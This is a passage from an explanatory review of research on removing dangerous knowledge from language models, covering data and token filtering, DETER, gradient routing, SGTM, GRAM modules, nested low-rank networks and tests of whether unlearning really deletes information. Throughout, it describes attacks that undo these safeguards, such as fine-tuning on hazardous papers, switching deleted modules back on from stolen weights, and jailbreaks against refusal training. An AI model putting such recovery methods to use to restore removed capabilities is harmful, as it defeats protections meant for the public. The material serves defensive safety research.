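| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
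| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The WMDP scores come from two altered versions of the benchmark, because a model can raise its score on the original without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original. Three other language models could all pick the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question, so the researchers dropped those from the first version. In the second version, the model is given each of the four options separately, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

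Random guessing would score 25% on either version. The filtered models scored about that with the options hidden, but 9 or 10 points higher with the options shown. Those extra points may come partly from skill at multiple-choice tests and partly from knowledge that the filter missed. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' low scores.

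To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WMDP's hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining, which attackers could generally undo within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on 80,000 of the filtered-out documents restored less of the knowledge than fine-tuning on the papers did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid the effect of the Circuit Breakers method.

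An attack of 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% the size of the models' original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt.

Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computing power used for training. But success seems to depend on the details. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this result with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, where one version of filtering didn't work. It is hard to tell why the outcomes differed, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

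### Filtering individual tokens

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents discards the harmless parts of documents it rejects and lets through hazardous sentences in documents it accepts. Models can learn from these isolated sentences. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from French phrases quoted in those pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the tokens about the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Only 23% of the documents in their corpus had no medical tokens. Their document filter rejected 18% of documents, but only about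 half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

The researchers compared two ways of handling a token that the filter flags. Loss masking leaves the token in the passage but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also skips that training, and it replaces the token with a placeholder so that the model never sees it.

For example, a filter might flag only "York" in the sentence "The museum keeps its store in York, beside the Ouse". If the word is masked, the model isn't trained to predict "York", but it still sees the word when it is trained to predict "Ouse", so it can learn that the two are connected. If the word is removed, the model learns only that something is beside the Ouse. Removal hides more, but it leaves gaps that make the surrounding text harder to follow.

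Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They found about 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, so that the label would cover all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

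Labelling an entire corpus this way would have cost too much, so the researchers labelled a sample and used it to train a small classifier, built on a pair of models that read the text in opposite directions. The classifier needs the context on both sides of a word because a term like "virus" can belong to medicine or computing.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. They trained a model on filtered data and recorded its loss on medical text, then estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

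slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. That means a model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same trend in models of protein sequences.

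The number sounds more dramatic than the difference in loss behind it, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Researchers usually describe the relationship with a power law, L = kC^(−α), where L is the loss, C the compute, and k and α are constants. If the filtered model's loss is r times that of an ordinary model trained with the same compute, the slowdown is

r^(1/α)

With an illustrative α of 0.05, a loss 19% higher gives a slowdown of about 30 times, and a loss 56% higher gives one of about 7,000 times. The larger figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because the largest model in the series used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. This assumes that compute grows with the square of model size, as is usual for models trained most efficiently.

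Other tests gave similar results. The largest models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Their free-form answers were correct much less often, and in one of them a model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media. Rathi and Radford were still able to train such models to refuse medical questions.

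A slowdown of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model knows before anyone attacks it, not how much effort an attacker needs to restore that knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested recovery separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until its loss on such text matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion weights, recovery took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training, and that share fell fastest with RMU.

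### When the labels are wrong

Every filter mislabels some text. Recall is the share of hazardous text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the text it removes that is hazardous. A developer can usually raise one only by lowering the other.

On O'Brien and colleagues' test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. The precision figure partly reflects the choice of test documents, since the blocklist had already flagged all the web pages among them. Still, the low precision shows why the researchers added a classifier.

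Glarou and Jaggi (2026) faced the same choice in *DETER* when they filtered medicine out of a similar corpus. At the setting that best balanced the two measures, their document filter would have missed 15% of medical documents. They instead removed a fifth of the corpus, which caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what they removed was not medical.

Missing even a little text can make filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by flipping some of its labels at random. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels would raise that to about 19%. The first small increases in error sharply reduced how much filtering slowed the model's learning of the unwanted material. Once the labels were bad, further errors had little additional effect.

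A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively. Even a crude filter removes a larger share of the medical text than of other text, and a big enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. In models of up to 521 million weights, filtering more aggressively brought results closer to Rathi and Radford's goal of removing medical knowledge while keeping the rest, but it also made the models somewhat worse in every area.

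Token classifiers also learned better from imperfect labels. When the researchers trained one on labels from a much weaker classifier, it became more accurate than that classifier, whereas a document classifier trained the same way became less accurate. Labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well for training a token classifier as labels for individual tokens.

Randomly flipped labels probably weaken filtering less than a real filter's mistakes, which tend to cluster. A classifier trained on scientific papers may miss the same facts in a lecture or an exam, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. Their corpus was in English. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering is difficult partly because internet text is in many languages and because whether a text is harmful depends on its context.

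Filtering worked better on larger models in these experiments, but Rathi and Radford caution that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether such models will need stricter filters.

Even with perfect labels, developers would not know exactly what to remove. These classifiers identify text about a subject, but developers want to remove the text that gives a model an ability. The two kinds of text overlap, but some passages may teach a dangerous skill without mentioning its subject. Researchers do not yet know in general which training text produces which ability.

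*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that depends less on accurate labels. It directs what the network learns from labelled text on an unwanted subject into a part that can be removed. In an experiment with children's stories in two languages, unlabelled text in the unwanted language also mostly changed that part. On a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than either of two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

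### Training against the removed text

A developer who has filtered hazardous text out of a corpus could use that text to make it harder to teach the model the hazardous knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and mixing the false papers into the last phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but brought no convincing improvement overall.

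Glarou and Jaggi got a much larger effect with DETER, which trains the model against the removed documents. Most pretraining steps adjust the weights to make the next token in the filtered corpus more probable. Every 50 steps, the algorithm takes one step that makes the tokens in a batch of removed medical text less probable, using a learning rate three to five times the ordinary one.

The backward step is the same gradient ascent that GradDiff applies to a finished model, where it can easily ruin other abilities. In this method, 50 ordinary steps follow each backward step and repair much of that damage. Glarou and Jaggi tried six gentler targets for the backward step in their smallest model, including equal probabilities for every token, but none gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

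The backward steps train against everything in a document, so they need a stricter choice of text than filtering does. The researchers filtered out the 20% of the corpus that their classifier ranked as most medical, but used only the top 5% for the backward steps. In a test, 94% of the documents that met the stricter cut-off were medical.

Training algorithms keep a running record of recent adjustments and use it to shape the next one. DETER keeps separate records for forward and backward steps, which turned out to be important. In a model of 113 million weights, sharing one record raised medical loss before any attack by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate records, so the suppression looked far stronger. But almost all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the final resistance was no better. Sharing a record also raised loss on biology by 25.60,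 compared with 0.57 for separate records.

Glarou and Jaggi then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needs to bring each model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model:

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
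| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

For models with about one billion weights, DETER multiplied the amount of fine-tuning needed by 20, and its advantage grew with model size. It increased pretraining compute by about 2% and barely changed the loss on general text. Models trained with DETER were somewhat worse at predicting correct answers to biology questions than models trained with document filtering alone.

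Undoing either method took very little text in absolute terms. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, and the attacker needed two or three steps to undo document filtering and about 51 to undo DETER. Those 51 steps used 0.01% as much text as the model's original training.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers. A model can quickly get better at predicting that text by learning the papers' style and common vocabulary, without learning much medicine. When the filtered model of 521 million weights matched the unfiltered one on medical papers, it was still no better at predicting correct answers to medical questions than before the attack. Glarou and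 Jaggi also searched for the learning rate that helped the attacker most, while O'Brien and colleagues used a fixed one.

On the medical questions, DETER's advantage did not last as long. Its two largest models scored lower than the document-filtered ones throughout a longer attack of 8 or 16 million tokens, but by the end they scored no lower than the token-filtered ones. The researchers have not yet tried combining token filtering with DETER. They also pretrained each model only once, and caution that the trend may not hold for larger models or for truly hazardous subjects.

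DETER complicates the use of a filtered model as the standard. Its models relearn medical text more slowly than models trained with the medical documents filtered out, so missing knowledge cannot explain all of their resistance. The backward steps may have arranged the weights so that medicine is harder to learn. That would be useful against an attacker, but it also means that slow relearning does not prove that a model has less knowledge. Researchers who compare a scoped model with an oracle need to test each model's knowledge as well as how fast it learns.

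### Deciding before training begins

The main drawback of all these methods is that the developer must choose what to exclude before knowing what the model will be able to do. O'Brien and colleagues had unusually good guidance because experts had already collected the papers behind the questions used to test the models. A developer trying to filter out a danger that nobody has catalogued would have no such collection to work from.

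Developers may discover a filtering mistake only after training ends, and correcting it can mean starting again. Retraining one of the 6.9-billion-weight models would take about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and retraining a leading commercial model would cost far more. Filtering also needs to begin early. Rathi and Radford found that starting after 40% of training made it roughly ten times less effective.

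Different customers may also need different knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) points out that filtering requires a full pretraining run for each combination of abilities. A developer who wants to offer every combination of three sensitive subjects would need eight runs.

Unlearning and then distilling lets the developer decide what to remove after the model is trained. Evaluators can test the finished model, find an ability that no one expected and build a teacher that lacks it. This requires a second round of training, which can take most of the compute that retraining on filtered data would. Filtering takes much less compute when the developer can identify a danger in advance, because it adds little to a training run that has to happen anyway. A developer could filter out known hazards first and use distillation for any that testing reveals later.

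Rathi and Radford suggest another way to serve several kinds of user. The developer trains one filtered model for the public, then continues training a private copy on the excluded material for people it trusts. They expect this extra training to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. The developer's advantage depends on having better data and more computing power, because it and the attacker would be teaching the same model the same subject.

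## Storing sensitive knowledge in parts that can be switched off

A company may want to offer the public a model without knowledge of advanced virology and give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a version that has it. Training a separate filtered or distilled model for each version is expensive, and the company has to keep every version running, even if few people use it. Several groups have therefore tried to train a single model that stores each sensitive subject in its own part, which the developer can later delete or switch off.

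This applies the security principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. For example, a payroll clerk can open salary records but not engineering designs. Most language models instead use the same weights for everyone who sends a prompt. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* adapts the principle by giving each deployment a capability profile, a list of the subjects its model should know. The public's profile might include no sensitive subjects, while the laboratory's might include virology as its only sensitive subject.

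### Gradient routing

When a network trains on a batch of text, it first uses its weights to predict each token, which is called the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight and uses it to adjust that weight. Ordinarily any passage of text can change any weight, so what the network learns about a subject can end up anywhere in the network.

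Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control where the learning happens. They multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the label of the passage. In simplified form, the update to a weight w is

w_new = w − η·m·g

where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate and m is the mask. If m is 1, the weight learns normally, and if m is 0, it stays as it was. In the museum example, the developer could set aside some neurons for York. Sentences with the label "York" would change only those neurons, and the developer would delete them after training.

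A developer who has such labels could filter out the York sentences instead. Routing may be more useful because it can produce a version with the knowledge as well as one without it, and because it may work better when the labels miss some sentences. Once the removable part has begun to handle a subject, it also tends to learn from unlabelled text on that subject, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

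A toy model shows why. Suppose an AI model's confidence in "York" is c + p, where c comes from the general weights and p from the removable part. Both start at 0, and training moves their sum toward 1. Each step adds a tenth of the remaining gap to every part it may change. Labelled sentences change only p, unlabelled ones change both, and the two kinds alternate, starting with a labelled one. Training ends with p at 0.68 and c at 0.32, so deleting the removable part leaves about a third of the knowledge. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled half and trained a model with no removable part on the rest, c would have reached 1.

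In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed what the model learned about predicting the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

They then used routing for unlearning, on a model of 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the total. The method has three steps:

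1. Expand: add new neurons to certain layers of an untrained network.
2. Route: train the network on all the stories, but on selected words in the forget stories, lower the learning rate for the original neurons in those layers, in some cases below zero.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the other stories to repair any damage.

When only some of the forget stories had labels, this removed the ability more effectively than every method they compared it with, including filtering.

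### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. The earlier method blocks signals as they travel backward through a layer, which also disturbs the gradients of other weights and still lets forget text change some weights outside the removable part. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the ones for weights it wants to protect. It treats text in three ways:

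| Text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Whole network | Removable part only |
| Labelled as harmless | Removable part set to zero | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

While training on harmless text, the developer sets the removable part to zero so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets that part to zero permanently.

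The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. The largest model had 64 million weights. In each layer, the researchers reserved 64 of the 2,048 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for Spanish. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. The researchers then hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories to see how much Spanish would leak into the rest of the network.

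With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on English plus 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, while a filter that misses the same text leaks 100% of it by definition. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers chose the missing labels at random and Spanish is easy to tell from English. The model predicted English slightly less well than one trained on filtered data.

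The second test trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, where the labelling errors were more realistic. A classifier labelled whole articles, so some biology also appeared in articles about medicine or chemistry that were not labelled as biology. SGTM outperformed both filters described earlier and kept some of the chemistry and medicine that the stricter filter discarded. On general subjects, it did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% to 6% less compute.

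The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that drops biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also drops related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, and as much as the stricter filter. The 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of the biology in the original training text, so the attacker had to repeat much of the original learning. Some of the resistance may come from the SGTM model's slightly weaker general ability. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match that ability, the SGTM model's recovery eventually converged with that of the model trained with the weaker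 filter. The models were too small for a meaningful test on WMDP, so the evidence is limited to how well they predict text.

### Separate modules for several subjects

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends this to several subjects at once. Researchers at AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and described it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* in July 2026. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

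h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Labels on the training data determine which modules are on and which weights learn. In the main experiment, the settings were:

| Batch | Active parts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text, 80% of the time | Core | Core |
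| General text, 20% of the time | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Virology, half the time | Core and virology module | Both |
| Virology, half the time | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

The core includes everything the subjects share, such as the attention heads. In the experiment, about half of the batches of virology text changed the core as well as the virology module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler description, in which only the virology module learns from virology text.

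In a smaller test, the researchers varied how often the core learned from sensitive text and found a trade-off. Letting it learn every time improved the model's performance on general text and on the subjects it was meant to keep, but deleting a module then removed less of the sensitive knowledge, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of what was removed. Turning on random modules during general training helps the core work both with and without them. When no modules were on during that training, the core worked well alone but noticeably worse with any module on, and when a module was always on, the core came to depend on it.

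When the model is used, the developer turns on only the modules that a customer's profile allows. A module can also be turned on partway. When the researchers gradually raised a module's contribution from 0 to 1, performance on its subject rose steadily while general performance stayed flat.

### What the compute ratio measures

The researchers report results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on all the data:

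compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's loss / steps in the ordinary model's full training

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology text falls to 2.7 at step 6,000 and 2.5 by the end. If GRAM has a loss of 2.7 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 0.6. If it has a loss of 2.5 with the module on, the ratio is 1. The ratio should be near 1 on subjects the model should know and low on subjects it should not.

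In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model of 26 million weights on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. They compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt unlearning, and LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model, one for each topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
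| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matches filtering, which is the relevant standard. But a ratio of 0.77 means that the model predicts stories on a removed topic as well as an ordinary model that is 77% of the way through training. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens, such as grammar and common words, from other stories. The inverse of the ratio, about 1.3, is roughly comparable to the slowdown that Rathi and Radford reported for token filtering, which reached more than 7,000. By that measure, the removal here looks tiny, though the two studies used very different subjects and amounts of data.

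### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

A more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights. The general data were 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The researchers added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized or proprietary code. Because the general data included general scientific papers, the modules would not score well merely by learning how papers are formatted.

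GRAM performed about as well as filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. With the virology module on, virology reached a ratio of about 0.98. Fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, but GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Each module had 49 million weights, and using one increased the number of active neurons in each layer by about 10%.

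GRAM saves compute by covering several profiles with one training run. The experiment had five profiles, one with no sensitive subject and four with one sensitive subject each. Filtering needed five training runs, while GRAM needed one, which took the same compute as training an ordinary model. The LoRA method needed just as little compute to train and performed about as well, so the fivefold saving is not unique to GRAM.

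GRAM did better than LoRA adapters when the researchers turned on several modules together. Its virology performance held steady with all four modules on, although the model had never trained in that configuration, whereas combining LoRA adapters generally worsened performance in each subject. One training run with four modules can therefore produce 16 profiles, one for each combination of modules on or off.

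GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In models of 400 million weights with half the labels removed, its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text it scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. Absorption probably explains GRAM's advantage on the removed subjects, but the researchers have not tested this directly. They also removed labels at random, while a real classifier might consistently miss the same kind of virology. The module might then never learn to recognize that kind, and the core would learn it instead.

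### Larger models and a small attack

The researchers repeated the main experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training data in proportion. GRAM, LoRA and filtering gave similar results at every size, and the ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew. The researchers think that small models improve on virology text mainly by learning English, which the core data also teach, while a larger share of a big model's improvement comes from learning virology itself.

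However, the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. In their post on *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the researchers caution that bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion weights and one at 5 billion. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients during training.

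The fine-tuning test was very limited. For each removed subject, the attacker had 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, about 0.5 million in total, and could train on them up to 200 times. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many tokens. The researchers who ran the smaller test describe it as a model of a limited adversary and expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge, as it does with filtering.

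The attack also used the same amount of text for every model size. This was equivalent to about 22% of the training text on each subject for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. The larger models' greater resistance is therefore partly a result of the test's design, and it does not show that an attacker who can collect more papers would find them harder to retrain.

Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. That training could make the core rely on the modules or spread the modules' knowledge into the core. The cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers, and all the main results measure text prediction, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone break into a computer. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

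### A separate part for every source

With GRAM, a developer has to choose a few subjects in advance. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, built a model that can drop any one of about six million Wikipedia articles. That is far too many articles for each to have its own neurons, so they share a pool. In each layer, 500 neurons are always active, and an article's title determines which 100 of another 8,000 are also active. On average, two articles share only about one of those 100 neurons.

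The always-active neurons can also learn about an article, but training on other articles tends to overwrite facts that only one article contains. The article's own neurons face much less interference, so they learn those facts first, leaving little error to train the always-active neurons. In a model of one billion weights, turning off an article's neurons removed facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles repeated. The resulting model closely matched one trained without the article.

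In another test, the researchers treated the Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's neurons switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. Fine-tuning undid a standard unlearning method within 10 steps.

This approach is better suited to withdrawing a book at a publisher's request than to switching off knowledge of hazardous biology. Facts about a pathogen usually appear in many papers, and the method is designed to keep whatever many sources share. A developer could treat all virology papers as one source, but would have to decide to do so before training.

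### Setting privilege for each request

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply least privilege to individual requests, using a model that someone has already trained. Their Nested Least-Privilege Networks, introduced in January 2026, limit how much of each chosen weight matrix the model can use. The method replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A, and uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

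W(g) = B_g A_g = Σ B(:,i) A(i,:), where the sum runs from i = 1 to g.

This limits the rank of the matrix (the number of independent directions its output can take) to at most g. For example, suppose the first column of B is (2, 1) and the first row of A is (1, 2), while the next column of B is (0, 1) and the next row of A is (1, 0).

| Input | Output at g = 1 | Output at g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (6, 3) | (6, 4) |
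| (3, 0) | (6, 3) | (6, 6) |

At g = 1, this matrix produces the same output for both inputs, so later layers cannot use it to distinguish them. At g = 2, the outputs differ. Raising g always adds possible outputs without removing any.

Reducing the rank of a finished model's matrices without further training ruins the model. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the matrices' factors, training the model at each step at both its maximum rank and a randomly chosen lower rank. When a request arrives, a monitor examines it, a decision rule chooses the setting g, and the network runs with that setting.

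They measured the trade-off on three simple tasks: checking whether brackets match, comparing the lengths of two strings, and finding a short string inside a longer one. The results below are for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. The adaptive rules aimed for accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95%, and the table gives the averages.

| How g is chosen | Brackets: accuracy (average rank) | Lengths | Finding a string |
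|---|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 99% (896) | 99% (896) | 100% (896) |
| Always the minimum | 92% (56) | 71% (56) | 78% (56) |
| One fixed setting for each target | 93% (75) | 92% (485) | 93% (299) |
| Raised in steps while the model is unsure | 94% (73) | 90% (223) | 90% (178) |

Raising g only for uncertain answers kept most of the accuracy at a much lower average rank, but it required running the model more than once on some questions. The same cut in rank also affected models very differently. Llama-3.2-1B kept at least 96% accuracy on all three tasks at about 6% of its full rank, so a low rank does not guarantee that a model lacks an ability.

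The tested rule also responds to how difficult a question is, which is the wrong signal for preventing misuse. If a dangerous question made the model unsure, the rule would give the model more capability. A safety system would need to consider who is asking and why. The framework allows this, but these experiments did not test it.

Rauba and colleagues searched for combinations of layers whose rank they could lower to suppress particular subjects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they found settings that reduced accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, while largely preserving it in other subjects. This suggests that subjects can be suppressed selectively in a small model, but the test used ordinary academic questions.

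Rauba and colleagues also checked whether low rank only hides an answer. They told a model to write a poem about the moon instead of checking brackets, then trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the model's internal activity. At high rank the classifier succeeded, so the model had worked out the answer without giving it. At low rank the classifier did little better than chance, so the model evidently could not do the calculation. The full matrices were still there, however, and the researchers acknowledge that prompts or fine-tuning might recover suppressed abilities.

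### Deleted parts and switched-off parts

A module that the developer has switched off is still on the server, whereas deleting it leaves only whatever copies exist elsewhere. With a hosted model, this difference may not matter to someone who can only send prompts. No prompt can make the network use a module that the company's software leaves out, unless the attacker can trick or break into the system that sets permissions. Switching off the module therefore protects better than training the model to refuse, because a jailbreak that defeats refusal still cannot reach the module. However, switching it off does not block access to any knowledge that leaked into the core.

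The difference becomes decisive when an attacker gets the weights:

| What the attacker can do | Part switched off | Part deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts | Cannot use the part without changing its setting | Cannot use the part |
| Download or steal the weights | Can switch the part back on | Has to teach the model the subject again |

In GRAM, switching a part back on means changing a 0 to a 1. In a nested network, it means raising g, which restores the original computation. In the Wikipedia model, a program generates each article's set of neurons from its title, so anyone with the weights and that program could regenerate the set. None of these methods requires fine-tuning. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, putting the deleted experts back restored most of the model's biology score, which gives an idea of how much could return.

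A developer who plans to publish a model therefore has to delete the sensitive parts first. This use has attracted interest in GRAM for open-weight models. AE Studio, the company that developed the method, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to the research as one promising way to make such models safer. Deletion would leave the published model about as hard to retrain as one trained on filtered data, if the small attacks tested so far are a reliable guide.

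Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can also remove a source permanently by setting its neurons to zero, although they only tested leaving those neurons inactive. Articles share neurons, so deleting many articles this way would gradually damage the rest. Removing knowledge permanently from a nested network is harder. The developer could publish only the first g columns and rows of each matrix, but Rauba and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would bring back the missing abilities.

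Theft is a problem even for a company that never publishes its weights. The company saves money by keeping all the modules on the same servers and serving every customer from one model, but a thief who copies that model gets every module. The company could instead put a version with the modules deleted on its public servers and keep the complete one on a more secure system for approved users. Running two models would give up part of the saving, and the complete one would still need protection.

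## How removed knowledge comes back, and at what cost

An attacker who has a model's weights can try to restore the knowledge its developer removed. Further training may uncover knowledge that the developer only suppressed, or it may teach the model the subject again. Test scores rise in both cases, so researchers need an experiment that distinguishes the two.

### Telling recovered knowledge from new knowledge

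Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and a developer in that world trained a model and then made it unlearn the date. If the method really removes the date, the final weights in the two worlds should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols,

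I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps in guessing the other.

Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Being told the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so a large gain on the untaught facts means that the model still had them. They summarized the result as a ratio:

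recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the untaught facts / accuracy of the original model on the same facts, with both models given the same fine-tuning

On Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining when the unlearning did little damage to other knowledge. This held for RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. Fine-tuning still restored much of the model's knowledge of dates even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on the knowledge to be kept to 25%.

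Deeb and Roger checked the test in two ways. They invented people with random birthdays, then taught some of the birthdays to a model that had never seen any of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They also built a model that they knew was hiding information, by teaching the birthdays to the first half of its layers and then training only the second half to withhold some of them. The model's accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 35%, and the test's fine-tuning raised it to 83%.

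When a model had learned the birthdays in a short fine-tuning run, however, the recovery rate was below 35% after GradDiff or training on wrong answers, although it stayed high after RMU. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make some unlearning methods look more thorough than they would be on knowledge from pretraining.

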